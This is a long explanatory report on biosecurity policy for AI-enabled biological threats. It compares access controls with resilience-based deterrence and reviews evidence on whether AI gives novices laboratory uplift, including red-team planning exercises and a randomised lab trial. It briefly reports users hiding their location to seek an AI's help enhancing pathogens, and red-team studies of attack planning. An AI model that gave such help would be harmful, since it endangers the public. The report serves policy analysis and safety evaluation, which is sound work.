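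Two other papers in the series are closer to working rules. Hanke and colleagues want a review before developers train a biological AI model if they could reasonably expect it to have a dangerous capability or plan to train it on sensitive pathogen data. This is fairly practical because many of these models have a single purpose that their developers know from the start. Smith and colleagues would sort automated laboratories into three tiers by latent capability, with stricter checks on customers, orders, staff and computer systems in the higher tiers.

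### Agreeing on triggers before a crisis

Triggers are useful only if someone has decided beforehand what to do when they are met. In *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official*, Panjabi (2026) describes a night in 2023 when H5N1 bird flu had infected a father and killed his daughter in a Cambodian village. The national security adviser asked whether to brief the president immediately. Panjabi's team had already agreed to treat sustained transmission between people as the sign of a real emergency. They compared data from nearby emergency rooms with data from earlier years and found no unexpected rise, so Panjabi advised waiting. The trigger kept officials from overreacting and would have made a real emergency harder to dismiss.

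Panjabi published this in October 2026, days after leading AI companies signed a voluntary White House accord that largely left them to decide when a risk was serious enough to act on. Bill Gates had said that AI crossed a threshold in bio-attack capability this year. Panjabi agrees, but observes that no response followed because nobody had decided in advance what the response should be.

Panjabi proposes three triggers and pairs each with an action. If there were evidence that someone without advanced expertise had used AI to solve experimental problems that once required expert judgement, models would be independently tested before release. If a worrying AI-generated sequence appeared in a DNA order or an automated laboratory, biological design tools would need watermarks and tracing. If there were proof that AI had substantially reduced the need for hands-on experience, there would be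 more screening at DNA suppliers, cloud laboratories and *benchtop synthesizers*, machines that make DNA in the user's own laboratory.

These pairs are less clear-cut than the bird flu example. Independent testing and tracing need to be in place beforehand because they would help officials notice that a trigger had been met. In 2023 the team also had a measurable sign and earlier data to compare it with, while nobody has an equally clear measure of how much hands-on experience an AI model replaces. Still, agreeing on an imperfect measure now would probably be better than arguing about one during an emergency.

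### Lists are easier to enforce

A scientist can check whether a microbe is on a list, and a prosecutor can prove that someone had it without permission. The National Academies committee of 2010 stressed this because violating the select agent rules can bring up to ten years in prison. A law with such penalties needs definite answers, which predictions from a genetic sequence could not give. A named list also lets officials trace material from one registered holder to the next. The committee called the rules "appropriately backwards-looking". It also noted that listing an agent is a policy decision based on economic damage, intelligence and available treatments, as well as biology.

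The committee knew that a clear line also shows wrongdoers how to stay just outside the rules. It suggested a "yellow flag" for sequences that were worrying but not covered by the select agent rules, to prompt a closer look without automatically involving the police. Many reformers now want something similar. Holko, for example, would keep the existing safeguards and add to them. The scientific obstacle may also be shrinking. *Beyond sequence similarity* (2026) argues that screeners could learn to recognise some hazardous functions directly. A probable match could justify calling a customer with much less certainty than a prison sentence would require.

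Capability-based rules also depend on judgement, and experts can disagree about what a project is "reasonably anticipated" to produce. Hanke and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest worked examples, training, at least two independent reviewers per case and an anonymised record of past decisions. These would make reviews more consistent, but people who understand AI, biosecurity and national security are scarce. Greenbaum adds that reviewers must be able to catch plausible but wrong answers from AI, and that courses built around today's tools may not teach this skill. Broad terms can also acquire political meanings. *Getting serious about improving biosafety*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, warns that people increasingly use "dual use research of concern" as a political signal rather than a carefully defined category.

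The burden on harmless research depends heavily on how a trigger for review is worded. In an invented example, 5 of 1,000 projects are dangerous, and a trigger flags 4 of them along with 5% of the harmless ones. Reviewers would read about 54 files to find those 4. If looser wording flagged 20% of the harmless projects, they would read about 203. Hanke and colleagues expect their review to cover only a small fraction of biological AI models, but they have not yet tested this. They also warn that slow or inconsistent reviews could push developers towards places with weaker oversight.

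Benjamin Trump, Cummings and colleagues (2026) argue in *Governing the AI–biotech convergence* that binding law suits well-understood dangers but is slow to change, while voluntary standards change quickly but lack strong enforcement. On that reasoning, governments would keep criminal penalties for listed agents and use reviews and revisable standards for newer capabilities. But someone who intends harm can ignore a voluntary standard, so governments would eventually have to make the most important standards compulsory.

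Compulsory standards would need clear definitions, and the reformers still rely on lists to provide them. Smith and colleagues define their highest tier partly by whether a laboratory could make a select agent or a microbe from the higher risk groups. Hanke and colleagues include a trigger based on categories of pathogen data because it requires less subjective judgement than predicting what a model will do. Under such rules, officials would still consult a list of dangerous microbes, but they would consider what a laboratory could make as well as what it stored.

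## Two proposals for reform: control of access, and resilience after prevention fails

Even with better triggers and clearer definitions, governments would still have to decide what to pay for first. Two American reports from August 2026 propose different priorities. RAND, a policy research non-profit, would concentrate on keeping dangerous tools, data and materials away from attackers, and on spotting the people who try to get them. Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026) expect prevention to fail sometimes, so *Deterrence by Resilience*, their report from Harvard's Belfer Center, puts more weight on limiting the damage and recovering quickly.

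The two positions overlap. RAND counts public health preparedness as a way to discourage attacks, and the Harvard team gives prevention about as many pages as readiness and response. Both accept that AI and cheaper biotechnology are making dangerous biological capability less scarce, and that older rules relied on that scarcity. They differ on where extra money and political effort would do the most good.

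### RAND's nine measures

RAND's *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era*, led by Steph Guerra, takes its title from the practice of placing several safeguards one behind another, so that an attacker who gets past one still faces the rest. According to ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026), the report covers only catastrophes at least about ten times as large as COVID-19 and deals mainly with preventing a release rather than responding to one. COVID-19 caused at least 7 million reported deaths, so ten times that would be 70 million. A government more worried about attacks on the scale of the anthrax letters might choose a different mix of safeguards.

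*A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (Owens, 2026) describes the nine measures as serving four purposes. RAND also sorts attackers into six profiles, from an individual or small group with few resources to a "near-peer" state, whose AI and life-science research is close to America's. The table gives an example of a measure for each purpose and the attackers it works best against.

| Purpose | Example | Attackers it suits best |
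|---|---|---|
| Manage access to information | Letting only legitimate scientists use the riskiest biological data | Individuals and small groups with little training |
| Disrupt access to materials | Checking orders for synthetic DNA | Individuals and small groups that must buy what they need |
| Detect signs of misuse | Pooling warnings from AI companies, DNA suppliers and government agencies | Anyone who depends on several outside companies |
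| Deter | Preparing health services so that an attack achieves less | States, which have more to lose |

A lone attacker depends on others for nearly everything. An AI company may run the model that gives the advice and a supplier makes the DNA, and either can ask questions or refuse. A government can train its own scientists, build its own models and issue its own licences, so a foreign company's refusal may only delay it. But a government also has territory and an economy that a rival can threaten. RAND would therefore deny lone attackers the means to attack and rely mostly on deterring states.

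Groups in between are harder to classify. ScholarPeer reports that ideologically driven groups are fairly easy to disrupt but hard to deter, and that well-funded groups, like states, mostly cannot be blocked. A group with plenty of money and no fear of punishment would be difficult to stop by blocking or deterrence. Aum Shinrikyo came closest to this description, and it failed because it lacked expertise, not because a safeguard stopped it.

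Timing is a good argument for spending on access controls first. Guerra told Owens that "luckily most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed". Pharmaceutical companies already restrict much of their data because it is commercially valuable, so Guerra worries more about open tools and data, including those from universities. A government can limit access to a dangerous dataset before it is published, but nobody can recall it once people have copied it. A vaccine factory built five years later would still be useful, provided that no attack came first.

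The layers can differ considerably. *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development* (2026), an earlier paper listed by RAND, identifies seven strategies. They include filtering the inputs and outputs of biological design tools, paying people who report safety flaws, enforcing existing protections for materials and equipment, and checking digital records before DNA synthesis. The paper also lists surveillance and attribution, although both are central to the case for resilience as well.

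### When layers fail together

Suppose that four safeguards each stop 70% of attempts and that they fail independently, so getting past one makes it no easier to get past another. Each lets through 30%, so all four together let through 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or about 0.8%, and stop more than 99%.

Now suppose that a shared weakness makes all four fail together in 10% of cases, and that they work as before in the other 90%. The share that gets through is then 10% plus 90% of 0.8%, or about 10.7%, which is about thirteen times the earlier 0.8%. All these figures are invented.

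| Arrangement | Attempts that get through |
|---|---|
| One safeguard | 30% |
| Four independent safeguards | 0.8% |
| Four safeguards with a shared weakness | 10.7% |
| The same four, plus a fifth with the same weakness | 10.2% |
| The same four, plus a fifth without it | 3.2% |

Adding a fifth safeguard with the same weakness as the other four hardly helps, while adding one without that weakness cuts failures by 70%. Governments should therefore care less about the number of safeguards than about the weaknesses they share. If four checks all use the same list of dangerous sequences, they will all miss any sequence the list omits. National rules all stop applying at the border, and ScholarPeer reports that several of RAND's measures weaken if the United States acts alone.

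Testing each safeguard separately could miss joint failures. In a variant of the example, each of the four safeguards still stops 70% of attempts overall, and the joint failures are included in the 30% it misses. Separate tests would find nothing unusual, yet about 10.2% of attempts would get past all four, so someone has to test the safeguards together. *Building Resilience Against Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Biological Threats* (Attal-Juncqua, Tarangelo and colleagues, 2026) describes an early step, a January workshop where 22 participants worked out what each proposed safeguard depended on and how it might fail.

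Repeated attempts also raise the risk. If each attempt has a 0.8% chance of getting through, a hundred independent attempts have about a 55% chance of producing at least one success. This assumes that people who fail can try again, as they can when a supplier refuses an order and tells nobody. Reporting a serious case may end the attempts. RAND's proposal to pool warnings would help detect repeated attempts, because one odd request may mean nothing by itself but look alarming beside two others.

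AI companies already catch some requests for help with dangerous biological work. *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* (Kaelber, 2026) cites five cases, disclosed by Anthropic, in which users concealed their country and sought Claude's help to enhance a pathogen or toxin. Anthropic could see these requests because they came through its own service, but it would not see requests to an open-weight model, which anyone can download and alter, running on a private computer.

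### The case for resilience

The Harvard team starts from the two traditional ways of deterring an attack. *Deterrence by denial* means preventing an adversary from getting a capability or achieving anything with it. *Deterrence by punishment* means threatening retaliation or making the attacker an outcast. Both worked best when few states had the capability and a victim could tell which of them had attacked.

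Denying people access to dangerous biological capability gets harder as it spreads, because the controls have to stop more people. The tools are also used in ordinary medical research and industry, so a government cannot lock them up as it might lock up plutonium. Punishment gets harder too, because the victim must know who was responsible. An outbreak may look natural for weeks, and a covert attacker will deny responsibility. A threat to retaliate means much less to any one person when thousands of people could have made the pathogen, because investigators no longer have the short list of suspects they would have if only five governments could have made it.

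The team proposes *deterrence by resilience*. They define resilience as a sustained ability to reduce the harm from a biological incident and recover quickly, whether the cause is natural, accidental or deliberate. An attacker has less to gain if they expect the victim to spot an outbreak early, treat the sick and reopen its economy. The team argues that this can discourage attacks even when the victim cannot identify the attacker.

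A simple model of an attacker who weighs gains and losses shows how this could work. Such an attacker goes ahead only if:

chance of success × value of success > cost of the attempt + chance of being identified × punishment

Access controls lower the chance of success and raise the cost. Threats of retaliation raise the punishment. Resilience lowers the value of success.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a successful attack would be worth 100 to a government and has a 50% chance of success. The attempt would use resources worth 10 and carry a 20% chance of a punishment equivalent to losing 150. The expected gain is 50 and the expected loss is 40, so the government attacks. If resilience halves the value of success, the expected gain falls to 25, which is less than the expected loss, so the government does not attack.

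But if more actors become capable and the chance of identification falls to 4%, the attacker's expected loss is only 16, so the attack is again worth making, even with its value halved. Resilience still makes attacks less attractive when attribution is poor, as the team argues, but here it would have to cut the attack's value by more than half to deter the attacker.

Sherwood-Randall and colleagues define denial to include keeping an adversary from achieving its objectives, so resilience is arguably a form of denial applied after a release. The new part is their emphasis on resilience. They want international guardrails for AI-enabled biotechnology, but they also want governments to be sceptical that the guardrails will work.

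Many of their recommendations concern preparing before an emergency. Besides better surveillance and faster countermeasures, they propose a reserve of private laboratories, computing power and factories that the government could call on in an emergency. They model it on the Civil Reserve Air Fleet, through which American airlines commit aircraft for military use in a crisis. Major hospitals would keep clinical trial teams and contracts ready, and a trust fund would release emergency money automatically when certain conditions were met.

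The Pentagon is taking more interest in this kind of deterrence. Two years earlier, there was little evident concern about whether US deterrence worked for biological threats, according to CGSR (2026), the centre that ran the March workshop at Lawrence Livermore. Its summary concludes that most of the technology for a strong defence now exists, but that nobody has combined it into a working system.

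### Attackers who do not calculate this way

The model fits a government seeking military advantage better than a cult seeking as many deaths as possible. The government gains less if the other side recovers in a week, but the cult may still consider a smaller number of deaths worth the effort. In the invented example, an attacker with no fear of punishment faces only the cost of 10, so halving the value of success still leaves an expected gain of 25 and the attack goes ahead.

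After its biological weapons failed, Aum Shinrikyo attacked people with nerve gas. Strong defences against biological weapons might similarly push a group towards another weapon, which would be a success for biosecurity but might not save many lives.

Resilience may not deter attackers who want attention. The anthrax letters killed few people, but the Justice Department did not close the case until 2010, more than eight years later. Good medical care could have reduced the deaths without making the letters much less frightening. Someone acting on a private grudge may not think about national recovery. No government can deter an accident like the one at Sverdlovsk, because nobody decided to cause it.

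Evidence about deterrence is scarce, since a deterred attack leaves little trace. Al-Zawahiri's remark that American warnings had drawn al-Qaeda's attention to biological weapons suggests that at least one terrorist leader cared how easy such weapons looked. If so, visible defences could discourage attackers, but one remark is weak evidence for this.

Deterrence by resilience would most plausibly work on states. CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, judged them unlikely to launch large biological attacks in the near term because the weapons are unwieldy and imprecise, and resilience would make the weapons even less useful. But a country that can protect its people from an epidemic has less to fear from starting one, so a suspicious rival might misread large vaccine stocks as preparation for an attack. Scharfman and Strahle (2026), in *Biosecurity Strategy*, recall that the Soviet Union stockpiled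 vaccines for its own population while it expanded its weapons programme. The Harvard team recommends talks with China on reducing biological risks, and openness about what the stocks are for would be a sensible subject for those talks.

So calling the proposal "deterrence" overstates its effect on terrorists. It would keep much of its value even if it deterred nobody, because early treatment would still help patients. RAND's measures are better suited to people who ignore the likely consequences, since a refused order stops them regardless of what they want.

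### What each proposal costs

Access controls take time from honest scientists, who vastly outnumber attackers. Guerra accepts that biology is open because its purpose is discovery and saving lives, and she thinks this openness is good. She proposes producing more data for curing diseases but letting only legitimate scientists use the data most vulnerable to misuse. That would spare most researchers if the risky portion stays small and the checks are quick. It would be hardest on legitimate scientists who are difficult to verify, such as those at little-known institutions.

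Anthropic has already made a choice of this kind. In August 2026 it reported that Claude had designed proteins that bind to 14 targets, an important step in developing drugs. Owens notes that the company does not make protein design generally available in its most capable model, for fear of misuse. Some researchers go without a useful tool because of what a few others might do with it.

Access controls also have gaps. Another Belfer Center report describes the safeguards on leading AI models as mostly voluntary and notes that DNA screening does not bind the whole private market. Supporters of access control can reply that incomplete controls still stop people who lack the skill or patience to look for gaps. Scharfman and Strahle, who write for BlueDot Impact, an organisation that runs biosecurity courses and funds new projects, call this kind of defence "Delay". Delay is a reasonable thing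 to expect from access controls, but it is worth little unless someone uses the time to build other defences.

Resilience is slow and expensive, and it begins after something has gone wrong. The first patients fall ill before anyone recognises the outbreak. A quick recovery will not console people who have lost relatives. For events as large as those RAND considers, accepting even a tenth of the harm could mean millions of deaths.

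Scharfman and Strahle add that AI helps attackers faster than defenders, because software can improve quickly while physical defences take time to build. *Asymmetries in Biosecurity*, a summary of an earlier RAND analysis, also concludes that attackers have the overall advantage. The one advantage it finds for defenders is that they have more money and infrastructure and can work openly, while attackers have to hide.

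AI can help defenders too. Issues in Science and Technology's *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (2026) argues that AI's ability to expand the solutions deserves at least as much attention as its threats. NTI's *AIxBio = Big Promise + New Risks* lists detecting outbreaks early and developing vaccines faster among AI's uses, and suggests that such defences could make biological weapons less appealing. But a better vaccine design would still need a factory and trial patients, which supports the Harvard team's plan to have contracts and trial teams ready in advance.

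The best reply to objections about cost is that resilience also helps against natural outbreaks. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues cite an International Monetary Fund estimate that COVID-19 cost the world about $13.8 trillion in lost output through 2024. Preparations that cut the losses from a similar pandemic by 1% would save about $138 billion. Access controls would save nothing in a natural pandemic, because there is no attacker to keep from getting tools or materials.

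Neither programme is quick. ScholarPeer reports that the hardest of RAND's measures would take more than four years. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues cite an estimate by METR, an AI evaluation organisation, that the length of tasks AI agents can complete has been doubling about every 4.3 months. At that rate, it would double about eleven times in four years. METR mainly tested software work, so the trend may not hold for laboratory biology. Even so, a programme designed around today's models could be badly out of date by the time it was finished.

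### How the balance could change

An invented example shows how the choice depends on the chance of an attack. Suppose a government expects three natural pandemics over a long period, each causing one unit of harm, about as much as COVID-19. It also faces some chance of one deliberate attack causing ten units, RAND's threshold. For the same money, the government can buy access controls that halve the chance of the attack, or resilience that reduces the harm from every outbreak by 30%.

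| Chance of the attack | Expected harm with neither | Harm avoided by access controls | Harm avoided by resilience |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.0 | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| 45% | 7.5 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| 80% | 11.0 | 4.0 | 3.3 |

Resilience does better when an attack is unlikely, because natural pandemics then account for most of the harm. Access controls do better when the probability of an attack is above 45%. That break-even point depends on resilience working as well against an engineered pathogen as against a natural one. If resilience reduced the harm from an attack by only 10%, the break-even point would fall to about 23%. The break-even point would rise if strong defences also discouraged some attackers.

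The example leaves out diminishing returns. The first million dollars spent on finding a safeguard's obvious flaws may achieve more than the next hundred million, and the same is true of preparing hospitals. A sensible government would therefore fund both. Hospitals and vaccine factories also do not depend on recognising the attacker or the order beforehand, so they are unlikely to share the weaknesses of the access controls. The earlier arithmetic shows why this is valuable.

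### Evidence that would settle more of the argument

Knowing who is likely to attack would be most useful. Blocking access to information and materials could remove much of the danger if most of it comes from people with little training, but would do much less if it comes from states or from experts who already have what they need. RAND's six profiles describe possible attackers but do not give the number of people in each, and that number may change as AI improves. Trials that measure how much AI helps beginners in a real laboratory are directly relevant to this question.

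Governments also need to know how often safeguards fail together. They could commission authorised tests of the whole chain, using harmless materials, and compare the results with tests of each safeguard alone. A large gap would be a reason to replace some safeguards before adding more. Governments could also measure the burden on legitimate scientists by counting how many the same checks delay, and for how long.

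Drills and natural outbreaks can test resilience by showing how long a country takes to notice a new disease and how quickly treatment reaches patients. If those times barely improve after several years of spending, the case for resilience becomes much weaker. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) used a government exercise to look for gaps of this kind. It called for both closer monitoring of who is gaining dangerous capabilities and better early warning of outbreaks, so the exercise did not favour one strategy over the other.

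It will be harder to learn whether preparedness changes attackers' minds. Interviews, court records and captured documents might show why some groups gave up on biological weapons or never considered them. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* makes nine falsifiable predictions about how a first major attack might happen, but only such an attack could test them fully.

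Governments can plan some of their responses in advance. *Risk Thresholds and Policy Responses for AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Lee, 2026) links hazardous capabilities in biological tools to policy responses, including steps to take before a tool reaches the threshold. Governments could use the same method to divide the budget between access controls and resilience. Proof that AI lets beginners do difficult laboratory work would justify faster spending on access controls, as long as suppliers can still refuse beginners something they need. If open-weight models and unregulated suppliers already provide everything beginners need, more of the money should go to resilience.

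## Does AI give novices practical laboratory ability?

Nobody has yet shown that AI lets beginners do difficult laboratory work. The best evidence that it doesn't comes from a trial in the summer of 2025, whose participants used models that are now well behind the best ones. AI systems have since kept improving on written biology tests, and Anthropic treats its newest models as if they could help people with a basic technical education make a known weapon.

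The dispute is about *uplift*, the ability a person gains from an AI system beyond what their other resources would give them. A model can answer hard virology questions and still give a beginner very little uplift, because the beginner can't use the answers or could have found them with a search engine. Both sides draw on four kinds of evidence, and each leaves out something important.

| Evidence | What it measures | What it leaves out |
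|---|---|---|
| Planning exercises | Whether people write better plans with AI | Whether the plan would work and its author could carry it out |
| Knowledge tests | How often a model, or a person using one, answers correctly | What a beginner would think to ask, and would do with the answer |
| Laboratory trials | What people manage to do at the bench | Models released after the trial, and whatever the organisers supplied |
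| Developers' risk decisions | How much caution a company thinks a model needs | Any new measurement, since the decision rests on the other kinds of evidence |

### Planning exercises

In a red-team study that RAND published in January 2024, 36 people played attackers and wrote plans for a hypothetical biological attack. Some had only the internet, while others could also use one of two language models. Experts scored the plans for viability. The scores were slightly lower with one model and slightly higher with the other, but Chan and colleagues report that the differences were not statistically significant. RAND concluded that the models of the day did not measurably change the risk of an attack. In the same year, an OpenAI test with 100 participants found at most a mild improvement from GPT-4, which was also not statistically significant.

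The RAND result is now mainly of historical interest. The study used models from 2023 or earlier that refused some of the participants' requests, so it partly measured those refusals. It was also too small to detect a modest difference. Later work has superseded it by testing what people can do in a laboratory and by running planning exercises with much stronger models.

Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes an exercise of the second kind. Five biologists with PhDs, paired with specialists in using AI, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from an imaginary engineered disease. Two of the five teams included experts on plant disease. The graders could not reliably identify those two teams, and the best of the other three outscored one of them on every measure. Seven of the nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model.

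A similar exercise with Mythos 5.2 followed in November. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the graders' estimate that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for an earlier model. But no report had yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. AI seems to let trained biologists do weeks of reading and analysis in two days, but the resulting plans still have serious problems. Neither exercise included a beginner, and asking people whether they could have managed without the model is a poor substitute for a control group that works without it.

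Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes an exercise in which beginners had five hours to write a laboratory plan using either Beam, the company's own model, or a rival called Kimi K3. Reflection concluded that neither model gave novices material uplift, but acknowledged that the sample was small and that one result was an outlier. Comparing two models also can't show how much either adds to an ordinary internet search. This exercise is the closest thing to a novice trial with late-2026 models, but the participants did no laboratory work.

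### Knowledge tests

AI does best on written tests. The Virology Capabilities Test consists of specialised questions about laboratory work that has gone wrong. According to Chan and colleagues, the leading model in the original study answered 43.8% of the questions correctly, compared with 22.1% for virologists answering within their own specialties. METR (2026) reports that OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of the virologists. Mythos 5.1 scored 58% on an updated version of the test in September 2026.

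SecureBio combines several such tests into its Bio Capabilities Index, which covers tasks such as troubleshooting experiments and writing code for laboratory machines. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* shows scores rising clearly from one generation of models to the next. Some newer models score below older ones from the same family because they refuse risky questions, and the index counts refusals as failures. A lower score may therefore reflect added safeguards rather than reduced capability.

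Those tests measure the model on its own, but a 2026 study tested people on eight sets of computer-based tasks. Chan and colleagues report that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate than novices with only the internet. A blog post, *Novice Uplift?*, gives the underlying rates as about 5% correct without AI and 17% with it. Those rounded figures give a multiple of about 3.4, so the published one presumably comes from a statistical model. The uplift is real and larger than any measured at a bench, but novices with AI still got about five questions in six wrong.

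Newer tests try to get closer to everyday laboratory work, and the scores are lower. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) took 20 real decisions from the records of drug discovery and genomics laboratories, gave AI agents everything the scientists had known at the time, and asked what to do next. The two best agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the grading criteria. They interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. A one-sentence hint often showed that they had the relevant knowledge, so they could be useful to an expert who can supply the hint, but not much use to a beginner. In November, OpenAI released its own set of 100 routine tasks (*Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*), partly because older tests rely on tidy images chosen for scientific papers, while real laboratories produce failed experiments and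 conflicting observations.

Some automated tests may be poor measures of biological ability. Anthropic plans to retire one in which models design DNA, because the company increasingly doubts that a high score means the design would work.

### The 2025 laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest direct test of novices, a randomised trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. The trial recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half were studying a biological science, so the participants were new to the laboratory work but not necessarily to biology.

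An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 people to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The AI group could choose among the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters switched off. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI before learning which group they were in. They then had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory, with no teacher. The organisers told them what to achieve but not how, and they had to pick the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

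The study had five tasks, ranging from measuring small volumes of liquid accurately to producing a harmless virus. Three of them, the core sequence, model the laboratory work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main question, fixed in advance, was how many people would complete all three.

| Outcome | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast: completed all three core tasks | 27.0% | 12.0% |
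| Actual: completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Kept cells growing to the required standard | 53 of 77 (68.8%) | 42 of 76 (55.3%) |
| The same, among people who attended at least 35 sessions | 51 of 64 (79.7%) | 40 of 64 (62.5%) |

The forecasts came from subject experts and from superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction. The forecasters overestimated the completion rates of participants both with and without AI, and they expected AI to more than double the rate.

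AI did seem to help with the cell task. People who used it succeeded about six days sooner. The difference in success rates fell just short of statistical significance in the full group but was significant among people who attended nearly every session. One such result among several tasks is only moderate evidence. Hong and colleagues also broke four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on every step except the last one in the DNA assembly task.

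The result of the cell task also fits poorly with the view that practical skill is the main barrier. The researchers had expected the task to be hard because it relies on tacit knowledge that scientists usually get from a mentor, yet more than half of the internet-only group completed it without one. But only nine people in the whole trial finished the core sequence, and the organisers had made the work easier by supplying the laboratory and materials, simplifying some of the tasks, and not requiring anyone to join the steps into one continuous project. Completing the sequence therefore doesn't show that someone could set up a laboratory and make a virus from start to finish.

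### Why the trial does not rule out a moderate effect

Only four people succeeded in one group and five in the other, so a different result for one or two people could have changed the comparison. The completion rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI cutting the chance of success by about three-quarters or multiplying it by about 2.6.

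If AI had doubled the odds of success, about 12% of the AI group would have been expected to finish, or nine or ten people instead of the four who did. Hong and colleagues calculate that a trial of this size, with so few people finishing, had about a 36% chance of detecting an effect that large. If AI had tripled the odds, the chance would have been about 73%. The researchers had planned for 18.8% of the internet group to finish, and their sample would have been big enough if that had happened.

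The researchers also pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 86% probability that the effect was positive. They decided on this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result. The estimate is most useful as a rough upper limit, since it is consistent with modest uplift from mid-2025 models but makes a fivefold effect very unlikely.

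The upper limit applies only to the models used in the trial. Participants began with systems such as o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. They gained access to GPT-5 about two weeks before the trial ended and to Claude Opus 4.1 four days before it ended. METR counts four frontier models launched during the trial, and the models tested were already old when the results came out in February 2026.

### Wrong advice from the models

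A null result might mean that novices lacked manual skill or that the AI gave them wrong information. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans tried to separate these explanations in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (November 2026). With other researchers from SecureBio and RAND, they reviewed the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks from the DNA assembly task, in which participants had to choose the right materials and method before starting at the bench. A good model should be able to help with that choice, since it is desk work.

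Sixty people in the AI group got as far as requesting materials. Their notebooks showed that, on their last attempt, 27 used the wrong materials and another four used the wrong method. Of the 29 who tried something that could have worked, 12 (41%) succeeded. The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 as having requested the right materials, although many had requested several options, including wrong ones. This made it look as though 44 people had failed at the bench.

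If all 60 had received good advice and succeeded at the same rate as those who did, about 25 would have succeeded, roughly double the real number. That estimate is probably too high, because the people who caught the models' mistakes may also have been better at lab work. But the reanalysis still weakens the claim that the trial measured a lack of hands-on skill, because many participants failed after getting bad advice, a problem that better models could remove.

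Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and answer badly worded questions much better. They think a new trial might find greater uplift. That is reasonable, but they based it on checking the models' answers, and nobody has yet tested the improved answers with a new group of beginners.

### How high test scores and weak laboratory results can both be true

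Experts write the questions in tests like the Virology Capabilities Test, using the right terms and including the details that matter. A beginner whose experiment has failed may not know which details matter, and may get a sensible answer to the wrong question. Hong and colleagues found that 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph could have helped with some problems, and that people who used AI more did no better on the cell task.

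Beginners also find it harder to notice a wrong answer. When experts tested Mythos 5.1 for Anthropic, the model gave overoptimistic plans, made scaling errors and offered figures that turned out to be guesses. It readily corrected its plans when challenged, but users who didn't know what to challenge caught fewer of the errors and carried them into the next stage.

Beginners also struggle to finish because a laboratory project fails if any essential step fails, whereas a test gives credit for each correct answer. Suppose a project has ten steps and a beginner gets each one right 80% of the time. The chance of getting all ten right on the first try is about 11%. If better advice raises the figure for each step to 90%, the chance of finishing rises to about 35%. These numbers are invented, and real people can repeat a failed step, as they could in the trial. But the example shows why someone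 can do well on most steps and still rarely finish. Today's low completion rates are also a poor guide to next year's, because a fairly small improvement in advice could more than triple the number of people who finish.

Tacit knowledge probably matters too. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube, where they could watch someone do the work, as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with AI came to think it helped them less, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

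Professional scientists seem to have a similar but milder experience. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a 2026 report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers use AI heavily but get less help from it in the laboratory.

### AI agents that run biological tools

The 2025 trial tested chatbots, not agents, which can do some of the work themselves. The difference matters because specialised biological software is hard for beginners, who have to choose a suitable program, prepare the data, run the program from a command line and interpret technical output. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of leading AI developers, argues that agents may do much of this for them. Agents could therefore make existing tools usable by people who lack the training, even without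 advancing biology.

The evidence so far covers the early parts of such a process. The Forum cites a June 2026 RAND assessment, which found that agents could already choose and operate several biological tools at a basic level. The Forum expects agents to coordinate longer projects "in the near future" and calls for testing agents and tools together, since testing either alone could miss what the combination can do. It describes its findings as preliminary, and they draw partly on experts at its member companies, which build the agents.

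There are also a few results from real laboratories. An AI system called CRISPR-GPT helped junior researchers carry out successful gene-editing experiments, though they were not complete novices and had a laboratory to work in. Chan and colleagues describe a benchmark called ABC-Bench, in which every agent tested beat the median human expert at tasks that included designing DNA fragments and programming laboratory equipment. In three follow-up experiments, code written by an OpenAI model successfully directed a robot to assemble DNA. This suggests that AI could sometimes get around a beginner's lack of manual skill without teaching the skill. Hong and colleagues warn that their trial should not be used to estimate the effect of AI combined with automated laboratories.

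### What the developers decided

AI companies cannot wait for an eight-week trial before each release, so they decide using the evidence they have. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections because it could no longer rule out that the model would give significant help to people with basic technical training. OpenAI took a similar precaution in July when it classed its ChatGPT agent as "High" capability in biology, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm. In August Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached an early-warning level for this kind of help.

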